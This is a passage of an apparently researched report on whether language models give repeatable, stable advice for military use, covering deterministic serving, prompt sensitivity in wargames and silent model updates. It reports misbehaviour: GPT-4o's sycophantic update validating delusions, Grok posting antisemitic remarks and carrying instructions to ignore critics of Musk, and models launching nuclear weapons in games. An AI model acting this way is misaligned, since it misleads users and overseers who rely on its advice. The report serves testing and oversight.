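| Xin and colleagues | Frozen choice of calculations | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |
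| Qi and colleagues | Fixed batch layout | 0.5 to 0.8 percent longer than standard batching in PyTorch |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they come from different models, chips and loads, and each of the four groups was comparing its own method with competing ones. Even so, the newer methods suggest that most of the early slowdown came from immature software and that repeatability itself need not slow a model much. A twofold slowdown would be hard to justify for half a million people's memos, but it might be acceptable for the few requests that help to rank targets.

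Few users have the option yet. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the mode as off by default. All the models vLLM has tested have downloadable weights, so an army could run one on its own servers and switch the mode on. With Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, it would have to ask the supplier.

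A model's answers can be repeatable even at temperatures above 0. Software generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request, so answers can vary between seeds and an investigator can still reproduce any one of them. This guarantee needs checking in practice, because Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

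### The same weights on different processors

All of this assumes the hardware stays the same. Zhao and colleagues expressly exclude other chips, software versions and number formats from their guarantee, and Xin and colleagues limit theirs to one installation. A different type of GPU, or a larger number of GPUs sharing the work, may split up the same sum differently or round differently inside the chip.

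Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this matters. (The paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, using two or four Nvidia L40S or A100 GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviations of their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A standard deviation describes the typical distance from the average of the 12 setups, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger.

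| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit (percentage points) | Accuracy, 32-bit | Answer length, 16-bit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, varied most. Their answers could run to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two models, so rounding had far more chances to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose, and each change could affect far more of the text that followed.

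The 9 points amount to fewer than three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance on every problem and each setup gave it an independent try, the standard deviation would also be about 9 points. The result therefore looks as if each change of setup gave the model another random try at the hard problems. It is not evidence that a model is better at mathematics on one GPU than on another. On a set of 500 problems, where luck averages out, the same model varied by only about 1 point.

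Yuan and colleagues attributed the variation to the order in which parallel threads run, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their sentence as an example of the mistaken explanation. The measurements don't depend on that explanation, because the setups differed in ways that change the order of the sums regardless of how the threads run.

Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison on three types of GPU, including the newer H100, with the same weights, software and batch size. Depending on the model and the set of problems, between 31 and 100 percent of the problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. Changing the GPU typically shifted the gap between the top two scores by about 0.06, enough to reverse many of the near-ties.

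More precise arithmetic reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues found almost none with 32-bit numbers, but these roughly doubled the memory and time needed. When they stored the weights in 16 bits and calculated in 32, they used 34 percent less memory than with 32 bits throughout. According to Cooper and colleagues, precision alone can't guarantee identical answers, because ten times the precision makes reversals only about ten times rarer. Their method fixes the order of most of the sums on every chip. With this method, the three GPUs gave identical texts in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, and differed on a single problem in the twelfth.

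They also nearly mistook the effect of a date change for a hardware effect. The template for one of their models, Llama-3.2-3B, writes the current date into the system prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of the problems gave different texts on different GPUs because the date in the prompt had changed. A tester who recorded the weights, the chip and the user's question, but not the full prompt, could have spent a long time looking for the cause in the wrong place.

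For a military buyer, this weakens the hash check described earlier. A matching hash doesn't prove that the weights will give the same answers as in the test unless the type and number of GPUs, the number format and the serving software also match. The Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks may not use the same chips as the test site. How serious this is depends on what the certifier approved. If it was an average error rate, the evidence so far suggests that the rate would stay fairly stable on different GPUs, though that evidence comes from small models doing mathematics and programming. If the certifier approved particular answers, it would have to check them again.

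### What repeatability offers a certifier

Batch-invariant calculation would help investigators most. If a model puts the wrong building on a list, a log of the prompt, settings and model version may not be enough to reproduce the error on an ordinary server. If the error appears once in 1,000 runs, investigators would need about 690 runs for an even chance of seeing it again, and more if it depends on a batch size that their server never reaches. They could in principle recreate the whole batch, but they would need every other user's requests from that moment, with their exact timing. On a classified network, they would not be entitled to see many of those requests. With batch-invariant calculation, they would need only the log and an identical installation, and one run would settle whether the model produced the answer.

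Deterministic serving also makes regression testing simpler. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, server load alone changed 60 percent of Qwen's texts, so a tester comparing texts before and after a software patch would have had many false alarms. On a deterministic server, one changed token proves that something in the system is different. If the supplier offered a deterministic mode, a customer could send the same few prompts every morning and notice a silent change the same day.

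Comparing the model's texts before and after a change works best for changes that should have no effect, such as a security patch or a move to another data center. When a supplier retrains the model, nearly every text will change, and the tester can't tell from a comparison whether the new ones are worse, so somebody still has to grade them.

As with the Patriot, determinism does not guarantee how a system will behave under conditions nobody has tested, and for a language model even an added comma is a new condition. Running the same test 300 times on a deterministic server gives no more information than running it once, so it is better to use the time to test 300 different prompts.

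Repeatability can conceal a weakness. On the ordinary server, the 8 answers in 1,000 that gave "New York City" were a sign that two continuations had nearly equal scores at that point. With the repair switched on, all 1,000 answers agree, but the two scores are as close as before, and a slight change of wording may be enough to reverse their order. A careful tester would therefore also record the scores, as Cooper and colleagues did, and look for places where a narrow gap decides something important, such as a grid reference or the word "not".

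## The same crisis described in different words: simulated military advice

Two officers who describe the same crisis to a language model in different words may get different advice, even at temperature 0. Researchers have measured this effect in simulated crises since 2024. In the main experiment, rewording changed the advice less than random sampling did. Users can reduce the variation from sampling by lowering the temperature, but they will still phrase the same question differently.

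### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models play a wargame set in 2026. China has stepped up its air and naval exercises around Taiwan, and the United States has promised Taiwan new missiles and sent a naval task force. Chinese militia boats crowd an American destroyer that is trying to return to port with a mechanical fault. When a helicopter brings more security personnel to the destroyer, the militia fire on it with light weapons but hurt nobody, and the American commander does not fire back. Each model acts as an adviser to the president and has to recommend, in one short paragraph, what to do next.

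Earlier studies asked models to pick from a list of actions, which makes answers easy to count, but free text is closer to what a staff officer would get from a chatbot. The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

In each simulation, the researchers sent a model the same prompt 20 times at the default temperature of 1 and compared all 190 pairs of answers. They ran 20 simulations per model.

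### Scoring the difference between two answers

To compare the answers, they used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A small language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, so "withdraw the vessels" and "pull the ships back" get similar numbers. The program then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text:

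R = average best match for the tokens of answer A, looking in answer B

P = average best match for the tokens of answer B, looking in answer A

inconsistency = 1 − 2PR / (P + R)

After rescaling, identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. To learn what the scores in between mean, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer general-knowledge questions and then edit its own answers in different ways.

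| Edit | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.08 |
| Reordering clauses or sentences | 0.17 |
| Changing the meaning but keeping the structure | 0.37 |

The study treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. At temperature 1, all five models scored well above what synonyms or reordering would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

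Even GPT-4o mini produced one pair of answers that scored 0.72. Both mentioned calming the situation, but they recommended moving ships in opposite directions. The first recommendation was to send more warships, so that the Americans would have overwhelming force if China acted, while telling China that the Americans wanted to avoid escalation. The second was to move the task force further away, send China a formal message and prepare more surveillance drones.

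The answers became more alike later in the game, after an American destroyer had fired on the militia and killed fishermen. The researchers suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses. Replacing the countries' names with colors made little difference for most models. Lowering the temperature made the answers more consistent, but even at 0.2 the inconsistency scores of the four OpenAI models stayed above the level expected of texts with the same meaning.

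### Twenty wordings at temperature 0

The researchers then set the temperature to 0 and varied the wording of the prompt. They wrote two alternatives with the same meaning for each bullet point in the scenario, then made 20 different prompts by choosing at random among the three versions of each point. Each model answered each prompt once.

Two answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly identical and scored 0.15. Two from GPT-4o differed more and scored 0.47. One of the GPT-4o answers advised reinforcing the task force with ships and aircraft and permitting non-lethal force against the militia. The other advised sending electronic warfare equipment and unmanned systems, and publicly stating that the American presence was defensive. Both also recommended talks with China.

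Rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at temperature 0.2 in three of the four OpenAI models, and less in GPT-4. In all four, it caused far less inconsistency than sampling at temperature 1. The paper's abstract claims that rewording with the same meaning can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling in most of the models, but the detailed results do not support this for the temperatures the researchers tested.

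Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects. In a second set of 20 prompts, the researchers switched to other crises, such as one between Greece and Turkey, changed which side the model advised, or told it that its decisions would take effect automatically. These changes produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, and 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is weak evidence of prompt sensitivity, because good advice for Greece may be bad advice for the United States. The researchers assumed that all 20 prompts called for the same decision, but acknowledge that this may not hold.

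Even the smaller effect matters to a certifier, because temperature 0 does not remove it. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of a question, sends each one ten times, and gets advice to withdraw in 50 of the 100 answers. If every version produced that advice five times, the variation came from chance, and temperature 0 would stop it for any one wording. If five versions always produced it and the other five never did, the variation came from the wording, and temperature 0 would change nothing. A tester who used only one version could not tell these cases apart.

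The researchers left Claude out of the rewording experiment because Anthropic did not guarantee repeatable answers at temperature 0. They report no repeat runs of an unchanged prompt at that setting for the other four models, so some of the differences between answers to the reworded prompts may come from rounding on a busy server. Some newer models do not offer the setting. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) notes that users of GPT-5.2 cannot set its temperature to 0.

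### What the similarity score misses

BERTScore is useful for comparing averages, such as the effects of rewording and temperature, but much less useful for deciding whether two particular pieces of advice conflict. Edits that changed the meaning, such as changing "Americans work longer hours" to "Americans work shorter hours", had an average difference score of only 0.37 because most of the words stayed the same. Two GPT-3.5 Turbo answers had a difference score of 0.39 even though both advised contacting China to calm the situation and keeping American personnel safe. An order to advance and an order to withdraw could therefore score as more alike than two compatible plans.

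The 0.25 threshold is also uncertain. The researchers set it by comparing texts with edited copies. Two advisers who agreed but wrote independently would differ in vocabulary, order and detail all at once, and the researchers did not measure how high such a pair would score.

They had first tried a program that checks whether each answer in a pair implies the other. They dropped it because it counted nearly every pair as different and so could not distinguish one model from another. In most pairs, the answers neither implied nor contradicted each other, which suggests that the models usually recommended different sets of measures and seldom gave opposite advice. A military tester would do better to define the decisions that matter, such as whether ships move closer or who may open fire, and count how often the answers differ on those.

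### Repetitions on newer models

The closest follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), does count decisions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Varying the countries and adding some framing sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

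| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43 percent is compatible with fairly consistent answers. A model that chose its most common answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers on only 44 percent of prompts. But it would give at least four identical answers on 84 percent of prompts, and the models tested did so on only 67 percent. They must therefore have given the same answer nearly every time on some prompts and split almost evenly between options on others, and testers can identify these prompts. Consistency also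 depended on the subject. When asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, all five runs agreed 99 percent of the time, and the answer was nearly always no.

The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, so these figures reflect both chance and any effect of the order. That effect looks small in the escalation scenarios, where each position in the list received between 17 and 23 percent of the answers. With no effect, each would receive 20 percent.

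A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

Translation is a demanding test of prompt sensitivity because it changes every word but is supposed to keep the meaning. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country that could win a board game by launching nuclear weapons at an opponent unable to retaliate. Each model answered 30 times per scenario in each of four languages. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and never in Japanese.

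Here the wording mattered more than chance, at least for one model in the evenly matched game. Most runs in English agreed with each other, and so did most runs in Japanese, but the two languages led to opposite decisions. In the game that Claude's side was already winning, a smaller change, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When the instruction named Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. The English prompt was otherwise the same, so an inaccurate translation cannot explain the gap.

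The game rewarded launching and its prompt never mentioned civilians, so these rates do not predict what Claude would advise in a real crisis. They suggest that American and Japanese officers could ask the same model the same question in their own languages and get different answers. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, but they launched in nearly every condition, which is another reason not to treat consistency as evidence of safety.

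Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. Its median peak on the game's escalation scale rose from 175, which stands for nuclear posturing, to 900, above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. A deadline changes the situation as well as the wording, and Payne built the deadlines into different scenarios, so the difference in GPT-5.2's behavior is not prompt sensitivity. With only 21 games, the tournament is also little help in predicting what would happen if the same game were replayed. But a tester who ran GPT-5.2 only without deadlines could badly misjudge it.

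Studies of 2025 models and their predecessors differ in how they treat wording. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), at least two reviewers checked each scenario for language that might push a model toward one answer. This can remove slanted phrasing but does not measure how much neutral rewordings affect the answers. *The Prompt War* (2025) reports 100 runs of each of 128 scenarios about military intervention, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the widest spread of answers. The same model had been among the most consistent in the Taiwan wargame. The spread may partly reflect differences between the scenarios, but a model that is consistent on one task may not be consistent on another.

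*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly defends the technology. It agrees that answers to national security questions vary widely, but argues that much depends on how users configure and prompt the model. If so, a good system prompt could make a model more dependable, but the prompt would have to be part of the approved baseline because editing it could undo the improvement.

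### Easy questions with known answers

Crisis advice has no answer key, so none of these experiments can show how often variation leads to a mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) identifies the best of the five as GPT-6.2 Astra.

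Part of the drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 89 percent of the time. The variants can also change the objects or layout of a picture, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. Military text work may go better than these figures suggest, because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Even so, accuracy on single tries is not enough to judge a model for a task it must get right every time.

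### Do human experts agree any better?

Human experts are inconsistent too, so it may be unfair to demand more consistency from a model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on exam grading, which finds that examiners disagree with each other and with their own earlier marks when they grade the same work again. In one set of British medical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail decisions.

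*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared language models with national security experts in a simulated military crisis. In the study, 214 experts, in 48 teams, played an earlier version of the Taiwan wargame, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams. The game was designed to have no best course of action. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. The equivalent figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models also behaved fairly consistently within a game, although early restraint had less effect on what they did later.

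| Players | Aggressive in the second move after an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Variation alone does not show that a model gives bad advice, but human disagreement has causes that a commander can examine. Officers can explain their reasoning, and a commander can allow for the views of a known hawk. The simulated team members rarely argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions. More capable models may simulate a debate better, but if an answer changed because somebody wrote "vessel" instead of "ship", the change reflects no military judgment that anyone could examine.

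These studies also cannot establish whether a model is less consistent than a typical expert, which is the comparison most important to the defense. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often teams chose each action, but did not give the same experts the same crisis twice in different words. Jensen and colleagues had no human players.

The defense works best for planning. Lamparth and colleagues point out that models could make wargames much cheaper and let planners try a wider range of ways to deter an opponent. A planner who asks for 20 recommendations benefits from getting five distinct plans, so temperature 1 suits that job better than temperature 0. The variation is harmless because the planner sees all the answers and compares them before anyone acts.

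Two officers who ask whether the same building is on a no-strike list should get the same answer however they phrase the question. The same applies to other tasks with a right answer or a fixed rule, such as copying a grid reference. Ranking targets is harder because experts can reasonably disagree about priorities, but replacing a word in the question with a synonym still should not change the order. A commander who receives a single recommendation in a crisis cannot tell whether another phrasing would have produced a different one unless the staff have tried several phrasings and reported where the answers differed.

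## Commercial models that changed while their names stayed the same

An officer who repeats a question word for word a month later may get different advice because the supplier has changed the system without changing the model's name. Commercial suppliers did this in four well-documented incidents between 2023 and 2025. They changed the weights in two incidents, the serving software in another, and the instructions sent with each request in the fourth.

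| Service | What changed | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What the supplier disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | Weights | Users, then researchers | Permanent | Dated versions, but little about how they differed |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Users and OpenAI's staff | About five days | No announcement beforehand, two explanations afterward |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Serving software | Users | About six weeks | A detailed report afterward |
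| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions in the prompt | Users | 16 hours | The cause and a new system prompt |

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The study used a temperature of 0.1, so chance had little influence on the answers.

| Task | March version | June version |
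|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code that runs once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion survey questions at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering multi-step questions through a search program (correct) | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam (correct) | 86.6% | 82.4% |

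The June version wrote better code but wrapped it in punctuation marks that look tidy in a chat window and stop the code from running. The update would have helped a programmer reading the code on a screen, but software that ran it automatically would mostly have failed. The update had the opposite effect on the search program, which needed replies in a fixed format. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the program rejected it because the format was wrong. Maven's prompts and workflows, written for Claude, could break in the same way even if a new model were more accurate.

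The medical exam score fell by only 4 points, but 12.2 percent of the answers changed, because the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

The result on prime numbers attracted the most criticism. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the study's first version had tested only primes. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of the model nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed which answer the model guessed.

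The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March version still scored 84.0 percent, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, which left only the hard cases. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly 19 out of 20 composites have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognize these easier composites. The June version labeled 98.7 percent of all the numbers composite, so its score was little better than guessing.

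Narayanan and Kapoor also made a broader objection that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from its long and expensive initial training, which suppliers don't repeat. Its behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper further training that suppliers repeat regularly. The study's figures partly support this objection. The prompt told the model to reason step by step, but the June version's answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. When the researchers left out that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from GPT-4 no longer writing out its reasoning, and a different prompt might have made it do so again.

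This argument is a good reply to anyone who thought GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou himself as saying that it is very difficult to tell, in general, whether the models were getting better or worse. The argument helps a certifier much less, because a certifier approves what a system does with the prompts its users send. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behavior can break a product as badly as lost capability. OpenAI offered dated versions but kept each for only a few months, so pinning one only postponed the problem.

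The tasks may also make models seem to change more than they usually do. Chen and colleagues cite the ChatLog project, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were less than 5 percent.

### GPT-4o and the tests that missed a fault

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions.

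OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached all users on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night its engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who used ChatGPT throughout that week got at least three configurations, all called GPT-4o.

The fault arose during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a scoring system rates the model's trial answers and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so a change board that reviewed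 them one at a time might well have approved them all.

OpenAI also tested the combined update before releasing it. Its automated tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding generally gave good results. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, but people enjoy agreement, so this trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up score. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so they had no figure to support their impression. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

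A military buyer could repeat the mistake. An officer who asks a sycophantic model whether a plan is sound may be told that it is excellent, and regression tests made up of factual questions would miss the fault. Testers could look for it by submitting the same plan twice, once as the officer's own and once as a rival's, and comparing the verdicts. User satisfaction, which Emil Michael cited in favor of Maven's new models, would be a poor substitute for such a test.

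OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It published a first explanation on April 29 and a fuller one on May 2. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found the first "relatively thin". By May 2, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year without changing the model's name. It promised to announce future updates even if they seemed minor, and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release.

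### Claude and three faults in the servers

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. They were right, although Anthropic had not changed the models' weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's September report, traced the decline to three separate faults in the software and settings used to run the models. InfoQ (2025) lists the affected models and most of the dates.

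| Fault | Models | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25–28 | Odd characters or broken code in some answers |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | The same |
| A compiler (a program that translates software for a chip) made an error | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks | Poor choices of token |

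The wrong servers in the first row were ones Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer prompts. An unofficial copy of *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the timeline. At first the error affected fewer than one request in 100. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread requests among its servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share of misdirected requests peaked two days later. Engineers made the first repairs between September 2 and 4 and completed the last on September 18.

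The compiler's error affected the step in which the software lists the highest-scoring tokens before choosing one. The servers used an approximate method for this step to save time. In the convoy example, such a fault could leave "dawn" off the list even though it had the highest score, and the model would then answer "noon" even at temperature 0.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and tries to provide the same quality on all of them. The faults affected different chips at different rates, so users' reports did not reveal a single cause. According to Anthropic, less than 0.0004 percent of requests were misdirected on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which also sells access to Claude. Two customers using the same weights under the same name could therefore have had very different experiences, depending on where they bought access.

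Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by quietly giving them a weaker model. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted taking too long to notice the faults.

A routine test could miss the problem because the misdirected requests may barely have changed overall accuracy. Suppose that a misdirected request was 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. When 0.8 percent of requests were misdirected, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 0.16 points, too little for any ordinary benchmark to detect. Even in the worst hour, when 16 percent were misdirected, it would have dropped by 3.2 points. But a user who got several bad answers in a row would have noticed at once.

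### Grok and the instructions that came back

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated software connected to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had accidentally added old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

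In a statement reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". If so, the weights would have passed a hash check. The company removed the old code, reorganized the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

Changed instructions had caused trouble twice before that year. In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes an xAI engineer who blamed a new employee and said the company removed the line once people pointed it out. In May, Grok began making false claims about crimes against white South Africans in replies on other subjects. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee* reports that, according to the company, an employee had bypassed its code review. xAI changed the instructions again in mid-July because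 its new model, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering some questions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Users could spot the February change because xAI let them read the prompt. Publishing a prompt is an easy safeguard, but it works only if the model receives exactly the published text. In July, other software added instructions before the text reached the model. To rule this out, a customer needs a log of the complete text the model received.

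On July 14, six days after xAI disabled the chatbot, CDAO (2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The incidents are weak evidence about whether Grok's weights were suitable for military work, because the faulty software served the chatbot on X and a military version would not have to use it. They are better evidence about how xAI controlled changes, since bad instructions reached the public three times in six months before anyone at the company stopped them. CDAO's announcement describes plans for agents in "a variety of mission areas" but gives no terms on changes to the models. The supplier cannot push a change to an isolated classified network by itself, but GenAI.mil now offers Grok for unclassified work.

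### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Suppliers have continued to change models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

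A customer who suspects such a change can ask the old questions again, but first needs to know how often the answers vary when the version stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on a set of opinion questions. Between the two runs, 2.8 percent of answers changed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27 percent changed, far more than random variation would explain.

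This works for multiple-choice questions, where two answers either match or don't. Two long texts from the same model almost never match exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such texts that needs no access to the weights and no cooperation from the supplier. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted source, either the original weights or the same service at an earlier date, and another set from the service today. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then calculates:

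distance = average match among the old answers + average match among the new answers − 2 × average match between old and new

The convoy example, with its one-word answers, makes this easy to follow if a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. The original model answers "dawn" 66.5 percent of the time, "noon" 24.5 percent and "dusk" 9 percent, so two of its answers match with a probability of 0.510. Suppose an update changes the percentages to 40, 50 and 10. Two new answers then match with a probability of 0.420, and an old and a new one with a probability of 0.3975:

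distance = 0.510 + 0.420 − 2 × 0.3975 = 0.135

If nothing had changed, the three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero. But samples vary by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance alone could produce. To find out, the tester can mix the old and new answers, divide them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the random ones, the tester concludes that the service has changed, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

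Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by storing the weights in coarser number formats or by adding watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected such a change 77.4 percent of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It usually detected when one model had replaced another, but missed about a quarter of the swaps between closely related Llama models.

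The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and tested it on encyclopedia articles. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after only 42 small adjustments to the weights. This gives a change board reason to doubt a supplier's assurance that an update affects only one subject.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so the researchers could compare each service with the original. Eleven of the 31 differed, including all four run by Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. At the 1 percent false alarm rate they used, they would expect less than one false alarm among the 31. Some services differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the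 answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

Each test cost less than a dollar, so a military office could afford to run one every day. The office would not have the original weights of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to compare with, so it would need to collect a reference sample on the day it approved the model and keep it. If a single test catches a change 77.4 percent of the time, three fresh tests would catch it about 99 percent of the time. But with a 5 percent false alarm rate per test, three tests would also raise at least one false alarm in about 14 percent of cases in which nothing had changed.

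A positive result means the answers differ, not necessarily that they are worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the change in accuracy on programming problems.

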